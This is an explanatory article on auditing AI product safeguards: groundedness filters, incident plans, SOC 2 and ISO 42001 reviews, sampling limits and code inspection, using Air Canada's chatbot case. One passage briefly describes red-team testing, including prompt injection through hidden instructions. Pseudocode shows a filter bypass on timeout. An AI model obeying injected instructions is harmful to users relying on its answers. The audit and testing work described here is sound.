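# Checking the safeguards of AI products: policy review, codebase inspection and red-team testing as evidence

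## What an audit of AI safeguards has to establish

Companies that sell AI products usually promise safeguards with them. A safeguard, which auditors also call a control, is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from the product, such as software that blocks unsupported answers, a contract term on customer data or a plan for handling incidents. In an audit of AI safeguards, someone independent of the people who build and run the product checks whether the company keeps those promises. The auditor can review documents and records, read the code and configuration, or attack the product to see how it responds.

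In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, then applied for the reduction and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

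Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary published two days later on Barry Sookman's website, describes the ruling as an incremental step, because earlier law had dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

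The important finding for auditing is that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Rivers had little evidence and did not list the measures that would have amounted to reasonable care. The airline gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and it cited the terms of its tariff without producing them. The decision does not show whether any software checked the chatbot's answers or whether anyone at the airline had ever tested the chatbot.

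### Three promises about one assistant

In a hypothetical example, an airline buys a support assistant from an outside maker and installs it on its website. The maker promises that its software checks every answer against the airline's documents before sending it. It also promises never to use customers' chats to train the language model that writes the answers, and that if the assistant develops a harmful fault, such as offering refunds that do not exist, staff will contain it within four hours.

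The answer check is a technical safeguard, which engineers build into the software. The ban on training is a legal safeguard, which a contract or policy sets. Containment is an operational safeguard, which staff have to carry out when it is needed.

In practice, the types depend on each other. The training ban is a sentence in a contract, but to honor it, engineers must keep the chats out of any training data. If the maker rents its language model from another company, the chats go to that company too, and the promise then depends on a second contract that the airline may never have seen. Under AIUC-1, a private audit standard for AI agents, a firm should tell customers how it uses their data for training and how long it keeps the data, and should also build technical controls that enforce retention and deletion. A separate requirement covers checks on how upstream model providers handle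 data. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) attached its standard to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

### How a groundedness filter works

The promise about checked answers depends on a groundedness filter, which is software that checks whether the supplied source documents support an answer and blocks, corrects or flags it if they do not. This check is necessary because language models fill gaps in their information with plausible but made-up statements, called hallucinations.

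Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant whether they can claim a bereavement fare after flying. The software searches the airline's documents, picks out passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt with the question. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives the usual name for this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, and describes its purpose as supplying a model with private or recent information that its training did not include. The model then drafts an answer to be checked: "We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You can apply within 90 days, even if you have already flown."

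Next the filter splits the draft into claims. A single verdict on the whole text works badly because the correct statements around an isolated error make it harder to detect. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses this by separating the extraction of claims from their verification. Its prompt requires the extracting model to copy claims verbatim, because a model that paraphrases might silently correct a mistake, and the filter would then approve a corrected sentence that the customer never receives.

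Each claim then gets a label or a score. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: entailed (the documents support the claim), contradicted, and baseless (the documents do not settle it). In its example, a subscription company's documents limit a trial extension to new users who have verified their identity. The claim that "the policy applies to all users" is contradicted, and the claim that the trial includes priority email support is baseless because no document mentions it. A third claim, that verified new users can get one extra week, is entailed, but the supporting sentences are in different parts of the documents. The tool therefore compares each claim first with short overlapping chunks of text, where contradictions are easier to spot, and then with the full set of retrieved passages, to find support that is spread across them. If any claim is contradicted or baseless,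 the tool flags the entire answer.

Commercial services tend to return a score and let the customer set the threshold. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly true sentence as ungrounded. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of claims that the sources support. In one example, an answer with a true sentence about the director of *Titanic* and a false one that puts Brad Pitt in the cast scores 0.54. In AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a threshold of 0.7 means that the service blocks any answer that scores lower. Raising the threshold blocks more unsupported answers but also more good ones.

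How these pieces fit together matters a good deal. Imagine a ten-sentence answer with one invented refund rule in it. If the score follows the share of supported sentences, the answer gets about 0.9 and passes a threshold of 0.7 comfortably. Under the rule that Yu and colleagues use, the same answer fails. A maker could run either design and truthfully promise that it checks every answer. (Google Cloud also offers a score for each claim, so a customer of that service can choose the stricter reading.)

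Finally, an audit has to establish what the product does when a check finds a problem. Microsoft's *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection* leaves development teams to choose whether to correct an answer automatically and silently, flag it for human review or block it. A correction rewrites the draft to match the source document, for example by changing an interest rate of 5% to 4.5%. AWS lets customers set the action to "BLOCK" or "NONE", and with "NONE" the service reports the problem but the answer still goes out. AWS also warns that when a product streams its answers piece by piece, an irrelevant answer can reach the user before the service has marked it. That would be hard to reconcile with a promise to check answers before sending them.

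A groundedness filter tests whether an answer agrees with the retrieved documents, not whether it is true. Yu and colleagues say that a correct statement counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text does not support it. The reverse case is worse for an airline, because the filter will pass an answer that repeats an old fare policy if someone has left that policy in the document collection. Microsoft therefore tells users to keep their sources accurate and current. It has also tuned its detector for English, which limits the detector's use for an airline whose passengers write in many languages. Even with good documents in the right language, filters pass some unsupported answers and flag some supported ones, at rates that testers can measure.

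A filter might have helped Moffatt if the software had retrieved the page that ruled out claims after travel, because that page contradicted the chatbot's 90-day claim. But this is a guess, since Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot produced answers.

### What an incident response plan contains

An incident response plan is a written procedure for who does what, and how fast, when the product causes or threatens harm. AIUC's standard calls for plans covering privacy and security breaches, outputs that cause significant customer harm, and hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. Moffatt's lost refund is closest to the last of these, though a firm might well argue that C$650.88 is not substantial.

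Every plan assigns accountable owners. For a breach, the standard suggests an existing member of staff with authority to bring in outside lawyers and specialists. The breach plan also covers whom the firm notifies (customers, regulators, vendors) and which logs staff must preserve in case of a legal dispute. The plan for harmful or invented answers lists immediate steps for designated staff: freezing the system, suppressing output, adjusting the model, telling customers and monitoring more closely. It also covers how the firm will explain its corrective action, with an executive's approval for significant incidents. The firm involves insurers and public-relations advisers as needed.

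None of these requirements includes a deadline for containment, so the four hours are the maker's own figure. It means little until the plan defines when the clock starts and what counts as containment. Moffatt received the chatbot's misleading answer on 11 November 2022 and emailed Air Canada a screenshot of it on 5 February 2023. On 8 February a representative admitted the "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The admission came 89 days after the answer and three days after the screenshot. Neither figure measures time to containment, because a chatbot goes on giving the same answer until it is updated. AIUC recommends that firms record the time to detection for each incident, which would at least let an auditor see how long a fault ran before it was detected.

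### Four claims that an audit may support

"The auditor confirmed the safeguard" can mean at least four things: that the safeguard exists, that its design is sound, that it operated throughout a period, or that it reduces harm enough. For the airline assistant, these four meanings are as follows.

| Claim | Checked answers | No training on chats | Containment in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | The software includes a groundedness filter | The contract contains the term | The maker has a written plan with named owners |
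| Its design is sound | The filter, at its current threshold and with its current documents, would stop unsupported answers | The term binds suppliers too, and engineers have a way to keep chats out of training data | Staff who follow the plan could finish in four hours, even at night |
| It operated throughout a period | The filter ran on every answer from January to June | No chat entered training data in those months | Staff met the limit in every incident |
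| It reduces harm enough | Few false answers reach customers, and those few cost little | Customers' private details do not surface through a trained model | Faults end before many customers act on them |

Professional standards make similar distinctions. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". AIUC distinguishes controls that are "suitably designed" from controls that are "operating effectively". Auditors call these properties design effectiveness (whether the safeguard would do its job if staff and software carried it out as described) and operating effectiveness (whether they did carry it out, consistently, over a period). NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems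 and Organizations* (2021) warns against reducing assessment to checklists or "simple pass/fail results". The warning is apt because a safeguard's existence is the easiest of the four claims to check off and the least informative.

It is hard to establish that a safeguard operated as designed throughout a period, partly because it can change by accident. AWS cautions that an update to its filter replaces the whole policy configuration. If an engineer edits one setting and leaves out the line for the service tier, the filter reverts to the older tier, which scores the same answers differently. The incident plan is hard to check because it may not have been used. If no serious fault occurred between January and June, the maker has no real response to show, so the auditor can assess the plan's design but can say little about its operation.

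Deciding whether a safeguard reduces harm enough takes both a measurement and a judgement about whether the result is acceptable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant drafts 100,000 answers a month and that 2,000 of them contain an unsupported claim. A filter that catches 90% of these lets 200 through. If it also wrongly stops 3% of the 98,000 good drafts, 2,940 customers get no answer to a question that the assistant had answered correctly. The 200 missed errors would be a nuisance if they gave the wrong location for a baggage desk, but would cost about C$130,000 a month if they were refund promises at Moffatt's C$650.88 each. The catch rate is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to show whether the filter reduces harm sufficiently.

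### Three kinds of evidence

Policy review means examining policies, contracts, plans and the records of their use, and interviewing the staff responsible. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, has an index of documents for AI audits that includes client contracts, privacy and security policies, the product release process, change logs, a map of the data supply chain and a list of the suppliers who receive personal data. To review the airline assistant, an auditor would read the no-training term alongside the maker's contracts with its own suppliers, compare the incident plan with the timestamps of past incidents, and ideally talk to the engineer on night duty.

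Codebase inspection means reading the source code, prompts, configuration and change history to see whether and how engineers have built a safeguard. The inspector traces an answer's path from the model to the customer's screen, looking for any route that skips the filter. The inspector then checks the settings, including the threshold, the document collection, and whether the filter blocks answers or only reports them. The change history shows when each change was made. To check the training promise, the inspector traces which programs read the stored chats. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, guidance from an industry body, asks auditors to verify contracts on the use of datasets and to assess whether technical safeguards and enforcement mechanisms are in place.

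Red-team testers deliberately try to make the product, or the organisation behind it, fail, and record what happens. They might ask about bereavement refunds in forty different ways, or insist that a member of staff has already approved one. They might also hide instructions in text that the assistant will read, an attack known as prompt injection. AIUC's standard calls for adversarial testing, and for hallucination testing by outside experts, at least every three months. To test the organisation as well as the software, testers can report a staged fault at two on a Sunday morning and time the response, or plant a distinctive made-up phrase in a chat and, months later, try to get an updated model to repeat it.

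### Who relies on the result

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to verify that promised technical safeguards exist. The paper covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the need is much the same for products built on such models. An airline choosing an assistant wants to know how often it will have to honour a refund that nobody authorised. Its insurer wants to price that risk, and a regulator wants to know whether the maker has kept to the law and to its own public statements. Companies already sell help with such questions. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Assurance here means justified confidence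 in a claim, based on an independent examination of the evidence.

All these readers need to know exactly which product, version, configuration and period the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models, surrounding software and users' behaviour change. AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in the spread of such audits, wants each conclusion to identify the system assessed, the evidence, the limitations, the remaining risks, the person accountable for the decision and the changes that would require a reassessment. It also distinguishes assurance from certification, which ordinarily indicates only that a product or firm meets specified criteria. It adds that the institution deploying the system remains accountable in either case.

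## The case for policy and record review

Auditors who favour policy review start from what a company and its staff have written down. Two established forms of assurance, the SOC 2 examination and certification against ISO/IEC 42001, rely heavily on this approach. Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, describes SOC 2 as the report that most online software companies get asked for during a sale. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI.

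The case for reviewing documents is clearest for legal safeguards, because a legal safeguard consists of its wording. Suppose the airline assistant's contract allows the maker to train on chats after removing customers' names. A reviewer has to read the contract to find that permission, because no attack on the assistant would reveal it, and the maker could start using it the day after the attack.

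Records can provide evidence of whether operational safeguards worked in the past, such as whether staff contained every harmful fault between January and June. A test in July shows only what the assistant and its engineers do in July, and the source code doesn't record who answered the phone in March. Tickets, call logs and messages do record such details, and staff wrote them before anyone knew which ones an auditor would pick. By contrast, the *Auditing Standards* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, warn that observation covers only the moment at which it takes place, and that people may work differently when observed.

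Records also matter if a dispute follows. Without documents from the time, an airline has little evidence to prove that it took reasonable care over a bad answer given more than a year earlier, as Air Canada would have needed to do in Moffatt's case.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm examines a service provider's controls under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Pierce treats everything except security as optional, so the maker of an AI assistant can hold a valid SOC 2 report on it even if no accountant has checked whether its answers are right.

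In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls as of a specified date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period. A Type 1 report dated 30 June could establish that on that day the maker had a sound plan for containing faults. A Type 2 report for January to June would have to cover what staff did when faults occurred.

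The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a Type 2 report. The company describes its system. Its managers assert in writing that the description is fair, that the controls were suitably designed and that they worked throughout the period. The accountant gives an opinion on each assertion and lists the tests that support it, with their results. An airline should read the list of tests first, because it shows how many incidents the accountant examined.

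The accountant judges the controls by whether they gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments. The three promises about the assistant can serve as such commitments, but the airline should check that the maker's description includes them, and how it treats the company that supplies the language model. The maker's managers may include the supplier's controls or carve them out. If they carve them out, the accountant's opinion does not cover what happens to the chats after they leave the maker's systems.

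SOC 2 produces a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* notes, and the report is only for readers who know enough about the system to interpret it. A regulator or an airline considering the product may qualify, but a passenger like Moffatt probably would not. The report's reliability also depends on the quality of the accountant's work. AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services, according to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page.

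Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and objectives for AI and the processes it uses to pursue them. *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors review the documented system, assess how well the company understands the requirements and look for gaps. In the second, they check that the company follows the system in practice. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set additional requirements for the certifying bodies because, according to ISO (2025), auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge.

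The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the standard without changes. An annex lists 38 controls, including a process for recording where data came from, a plan for telling users about incidents, and event logging at least while the system is in use. A company need not adopt all 38, but it draws up a statement of applicability that gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It also sets the boundary of its own management system. The airline should ask for the statement and the document that defines the boundary along with the certificate, because a maker could hold a valid certificate that covers the department building its recruitment software but not the assistant.

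The standard appeals to auditors mainly because it requires a company to leave a trail of evidence. The company must keep enough records "to have confidence that the processes have been carried out as planned". It must audit itself at planned intervals, and when it finds a failure it must look for the cause and for similar failures elsewhere.

### Requesting and reading the documents

The auditor starts by setting a scope, such as the version of the assistant that the airline used from January to June, and listing the records to request. For the ban on training, these are the airline's contract, the model supplier's contract and a list of every training run in the period, with the source of its data. For containment, they are the incident plan, the on-call rota and all tickets. For the answer check, they are the approved threshold, the approvals for each change and the filter's logs. The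 auditor should also ask for earlier versions, since a plan dated June does not show what staff had to do in February.

Reading a document "against criteria" means deciding what it should contain before opening it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives such criteria for companies that build products on AI models. For example, their contracts with suppliers should cover data privacy, changes to the service, communication about incidents, termination and the right to audit. The right to audit matters here because without it the maker may be unable to check what its supplier does with the chats.

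The auditor then reads the wording of the promise. The maker has promised not to train "the language model that writes the answers" on customers' chats, but it could still train the groundedness filter on them. This is a realistic possibility, because the Cloud Security Alliance's checklist for auditors includes ensuring that companies use logs of AI outputs to train content filters. An airline that believes its passengers' chats are never used for any training needs a differently worded contract. It might also ask whether "chats" includes customers' ratings and the summaries that support staff write, and whether the ban continues after the contract ends.

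How much more the auditor must read depends on what the maker does with the model. If the maker only rents it, the Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to review the maker's checks on its supplier, including contracts, certificates and audit reports. If the maker also fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected data), the auditor examines where the data came from, where the maker stored it and who had access to it. The most important document is then the list of training runs.

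The reliability of these documents depends partly on who provides them. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches them through others. A supplier's contract that the maker provides as a file is only weakly external evidence. PCAOB (2025) gives guidance on a new rule that requires financial auditors to evaluate the reliability of external electronic information that a company gives them. An auditor of the assistant could ask the supplier to confirm the contract's terms.

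A contract can provide nearly conclusive evidence that a safeguard is inadequate. If a supplier's terms allow it to train on whatever the maker sends, the maker cannot guarantee a promise that the data won't be used for training, however careful its engineers are. A well-drafted clause is weaker evidence that a safeguard works, because a company can break it, and some companies have not followed their own documents. Financial auditors accept a similar asymmetry. According to a note in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

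### Interviews and a walkthrough

The same standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. The PCAOB does not accept asking people alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective.

Interviews are still useful early in the review because they show the auditor where to look. The engineer on night duty might explain that reports of invented refunds always arrive in a chat channel shared with the airline. If the plan mentions only a telephone hotline, the auditor has learned that practice differs from the plan and has found a second set of records with its own timestamps.

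The next step is a walkthrough. In a financial audit, this means following one transaction from its origin, through the company's processes and computer systems, to its entry in the accounts. The auditor uses the same documents and systems as the staff and asks them, at each important step, what the procedure requires. A reviewer checking the incident plan would similarly follow one fault from the first complaint to the final correction.

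Suppose a passenger complains to the airline at 22:10 on a Saturday that the assistant has promised a refund that does not exist. The airline's night desk forwards the complaint to the maker. An engineer opens a ticket at 08:40 on Sunday and switches off all answers about refunds at 11:55. Containment took 3 hours and 15 minutes from the opening of the ticket, which is inside the four-hour limit, but 13 hours and 45 minutes from the complaint. An auditor who read only the ticket would record a success. Tracing the case back to the airline's inbox would show that nobody at the maker watches for forwarded complaints on a Saturday night.

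The PCAOB considers walkthroughs of this kind ordinarily sufficient to judge a control's design. Depending on the risk, they can sometimes support a conclusion about its operation too. But the PCAOB also holds that tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one, and a walkthrough covering one Sunday in March is weak evidence of how the control operated over six months.

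### Checking the incident plan against its records

An auditor can check many statements in an incident plan against other records. If the plan names the head of support engineering as the owner of every incident, the staff list should show somebody in that job in each month from January to June. The on-call rota should have no empty nights. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for immediate updates to contact details when people change roles, and for current contacts at regulators and law-enforcement agencies. The auditor therefore compares the plan's contact list with the staff directory and checks the date of the list's last revision.

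An auditor should check the four-hour deadline against the maker's contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance's tests include a review of the partners who could prevent a company from responding within its planned timelines. If the maker's own staff can suppress refund answers, the maker controls whether it meets the deadline. If the remedy requires the model supplier, and the supplier's contract gives it a full day to reply, the plan cannot work as written. An auditor can discover that without waiting for an incident.

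The definition of an incident deserves as much attention as the deadline. Many of the Cloud Security Alliance's tests, and the only compulsory part of SOC 2, concern security, but an AI product can give a harmful answer, such as a false promise of a refund, without any security breach. Unless the plan defines harmful answers as incidents, staff have no reason to open a ticket, and the maker can truthfully report that it contained every incident on time.

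Past tickets show how the plan worked. For each one, the auditor compares the times at which the problem was first reported, staff began to act and the harmful answers stopped. Where possible, the stop time should come from the system's configuration log, because a person closing a ticket can enter any time they like. Companies often summarise these figures as a mean time to contain, which the Cloud Security Alliance lists among its suggested metrics. But the mean can fall within the promised limit even when an incident exceeded it. For example, three incidents of one hour each and one of nine hours have a mean of three hours.

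The auditor also has to look for incidents that never became tickets. In its guidance for model developers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a complete inventory of models before sampling from it, and to test its completeness against training logs and deployment systems. The same method works for incidents. The airline has its own complaints inbox and its own record of refunds paid outside its fare rules, and each entry that mentions the assistant should have a matching ticket at the maker. A complaint like Moffatt's, with a screenshot attached, would be easy to trace this way.

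The last thing to check is follow-up, which is easily neglected once a problem is no longer urgent. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to determine the cause of a failure, find out whether similar failures exist or could occur, and review whether its correction worked. A reviewer would have treated Air Canada's reply to Moffatt about updating the chatbot as an open task and asked to see the change that completed it. If the maker switched off refund answers in March and restored them in April, its records should show what it changed in between and how it knew the change was enough.

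If no incidents occurred during the period, the auditor can instead review records of exercises, including their scenarios, participants and lessons. A live drill would be better evidence than the minutes of a discussion.

### How much a clean sample proves

Some safeguards produce too many records to read in full, so the auditor checks a random sample. Suppose engineers at the maker may open stored chats only with a manager's approval, and they opened them 2,000 times between January and June. The auditor picks some of these occasions and looks for the approval for each one. The sample has to come from the log of who opened the chats, because a sample from the file of approvals could never reveal a chat opened without one.

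Now suppose that every record in the sample is in order. Let *p* be the share of all 2,000 occasions on which the approval is missing. A single random record is in order with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all in order with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

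(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 25 records, 0.05^(1/25) is 0.887 and the limit is 11.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample of 25 would occur less than one time in twenty. The formula treats the draws as independent, so when the sample is a large part of the log, the true limit is somewhat lower. The table also gives the limits for a sample in which one record fails.

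| Records drawn at random | 95% upper limit if none fails | 95% upper limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

So a clean sample of 25 is compatible with more than 200 unapproved looks at customers' chats. Sampling is still useful, because checking 59 records takes a few days and, if all are clean, rules out a habit of ignoring the rule. But a sample supports a claim about a rate, and the maker's promises contain the words "every" and "never". Under the PCAOB's rules for financial controls, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, whereas a single chat in the training data breaks a promise that there would be none.

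The limit holds only for random draws. An auditor may well want to pick out suspicious records, such as chats opened at three in the morning or just before a training run. This is a good way to find failures, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project the results of such a selection to the remaining records.

When there are few records, the auditor should examine all of them instead of a sample. Suppose the maker had eight incidents from January to June. If all eight ended within four hours, the claim is confirmed for that period, provided the list is complete and the times are right. An airline choosing an assistant for next year, however, cares mostly about how the maker will handle future incidents. If the eight can be treated as a random sample of how the maker handles incidents in general, the formula gives an upper limit of 31% on the share that will run past four hours.

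### What the filter's logs leave out

An auditor can also learn a lot about the answer check from records. The approvals show who set the threshold and whether anyone reviewed later changes. The PCAOB generally regards an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, as long as the company has effective general controls over its IT. It also allows auditors to examine every item instead of a sample when they can automate the procedure. Because the filter's log is electronic, a short query can compare every answer the assistant sent with the filter's verdict on it, and find any that went out with no verdict or with a verdict of "unsupported".

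In the earlier invented example, the filter let 200 unsupported answers through each month. Six months of logs would hold 600,000 verdicts and 28,440 blocked drafts. The auditor could confirm that the filter ran on every draft and that no blocked draft reached a customer. Judged by these records alone, the filter would seem to operate almost perfectly.

A reviewer could not tell from the log that 17,640 of the blocked drafts were good answers. The log would also not show that 1,200 unsupported answers had gone out to customers, because the filter recorded them as supported, in the same form as good answers. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for this possibility: a note to its definition of a control states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

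The maker may have a test report that gives the filter's catch rate, and a reviewer should ask for it. But whoever ran the test produced that figure using questions they chose. To verify it, the reviewer would have to compare a fresh set of answers with the airline's documents, and would then be testing the filter instead of reviewing its records.

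## The case for codebase inspection

A log shows what the assistant did between January and June, but the source code also determines what it will do in situations that have not come up yet, such as a storm, a public holiday or a supplier failure. This is the main argument made by auditors who want to read the code. By reading it, they can find ways for output to reach the customer's screen that no tester would think to try.

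Suppose the maker built a "disruption mode" for days when the airline cancels many flights. While this mode is on, the assistant skips the groundedness filter to keep the queue short. A tester who asks refund questions on a calm day in June won't see this behavior, and if nobody has switched the mode on since January, the logs won't show it either. But the bypass is a single condition in the code, and an inspector who searches for every way around the filter should find it within a day.

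### What testing alone can establish

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why engineers of critical systems do not rely on testing alone. Their main example is the airliner, which is allowed at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failure. To support the airliner's figure by testing alone, engineers would need to test for about a billion hours, which is about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

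Aircraft are still certified, and their safety record justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the extra confidence to closely examining the design and construction. A fault is a mistake in the system that eventually causes wrong behaviour, called a failure. Testers find a fault only if it causes a failure during testing, but someone examining the system can find it earlier. If the examination leaves assessors 95% confident that the system has no faults, then *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely.

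The same reasoning works for the assistant. Imagine a hidden route that skips the filter on one answer in 1,000. It has a 37% chance of staying unused through 1,000 test questions. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, about whether such a route exists should still put the chance at 27% after 1,000 tests without an unchecked answer. Someone who has read the code and starts at 5% should end at 2%. (Both figures assume that the tester can recognise an unchecked answer, which is often impossible.)

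The argument is weaker for a support assistant than for a flight-control computer, because a higher failure rate is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testers might establish a rate of about one in 1,000 directly, provided that they draw their questions at random from real use and judge every answer correctly. By the formula for clean samples, that takes 2,995 answers without an error, or about 250 hours of checking at five minutes each. An airline that wanted no more than one false promise in 100,000 answers, which is about one a month, would need some 300,000 answers without an error. Reading the code would probably take less work than checking that many answers.

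### The dispute over access

AI researchers have mostly framed this argument in terms of how much access an auditor gets. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call an audit "black-box" if the auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal numbers and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, documentation, training data and details of deployment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still lists code as outside-the-box information.

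Two of their objections to black-box audits apply to the assistant. The first is that an auditor who sees the system only from outside cannot study a filter on its own. If a false answer comes out, the filter may have misjudged the draft or may never have received it, and these faults need quite different repairs. The second is that a company that knows the test questions can adjust its product to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An inspector might find such an adjustment as a list of special cases in the code or the prompt, unless the engineers made it by retraining the model.

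Still, the paper supports code reading less strongly than its title suggests. Its best evidence is for white-box access, which lets algorithms use a model's internals to find attacks that people and simpler searches miss. Casper and colleagues claim mainly that access to code saves auditors time when they build their own tests. They add that knowing how the developers worked can point auditors towards likely problems.

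*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice and because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues could agree with all of that, since it leaves open when an auditor needs more access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) supports black-box methods for a more practical reason, because competing companies disclose less and less about their systems.

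The most recent paper, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), suggests that more data or computing power may make an audit possible when a company refuses access to its model. This is plausible for some faults. An auditor who can ask a million questions will probably find a refund error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. But extra questions help much less when checked and unchecked answers look the same.

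### Following an answer through the code

The inspector first agrees with the maker which version to read. (Whether customers use that same version is a separate problem.) Reduced to a few lines, the part of the assistant that answers questions might look like this:

```
function answer(question, chat):
    if question matches a saved answer:
        send(saved answer)
        return

    passages = search(airline_documents, question)
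    draft    = model.write(question, passages)

    try:
        score = filter.check(draft, passages, time_limit = 2 seconds)
    on timeout:
        score = 1.0

    log(draft, score)

    if score >= settings.threshold:
        send(translate(draft, chat.language))
    else:
        send("I can't answer that. A colleague will help you.")
```

A real product would spread these steps over dozens of files, so it is easier to work backwards from the output. In this program, text reaches the customer only through `send`, so searching for that word finds every place where text goes out. The inspector also checks for any other code that could show text to a customer, such as code that emails a transcript of the chat.

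The `send` near the top delivers a saved answer without calling the filter. This may be harmless if the program saves only answers that have passed the filter, and clears them when the documents they were checked against change. Otherwise, if the airline tightens its bereavement policy in April, the assistant will keep repeating the answer from March until something clears it. The inspector therefore looks for the code that saves answers, and for code that clears them when a document changes.

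The second `send` is easier to miss. The filter checks the draft before the program translates it, so a passenger who writes in Portuguese gets a text that no filter has checked. A translation that drops the word "not" can turn a refusal into a promise. The maker might well have chosen this order because some filters work best in English, but it means the promise to check every answer holds only for the English drafts.

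The verdict itself has a real effect here, since a low score leads to a refusal and a handover to staff.

The code doesn't contain the threshold. The program reads it from `settings`, so the inspector has to find out where the maker stores the value and which accounts can change it. Suppose anyone with a support account can set it to zero on a web page without a second approval. The maker's file of approvals lists only the changes that managers approved. The inspector learns that a change without approval is possible, and can then look for one in the settings history.

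### When the filter runs out of time

The line after `on timeout` is the most serious problem in the program. If the filter does not reply within two seconds, the program gives the draft a perfect score and sends it unchecked. An engineer may have had a decent reason, because customers dislike a chat that hangs. The change history might date the line to 14 February, with the note "stop chats freezing during storm". In that case, the maker's promise was true on this route in January but has been false since that change.

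Suppose that a quarter of the month's 100,000 drafts arrive at busy times, and that 2% of calls to the filter time out under this load. The assistant then sends 500 unchecked answers a month. If two in every hundred drafts contain an unsupported claim, as we assumed earlier, ten of the 500 do, and a working filter would have stopped nine of them. The number of unsupported answers that reach customers therefore rises from 200 a month to 209.

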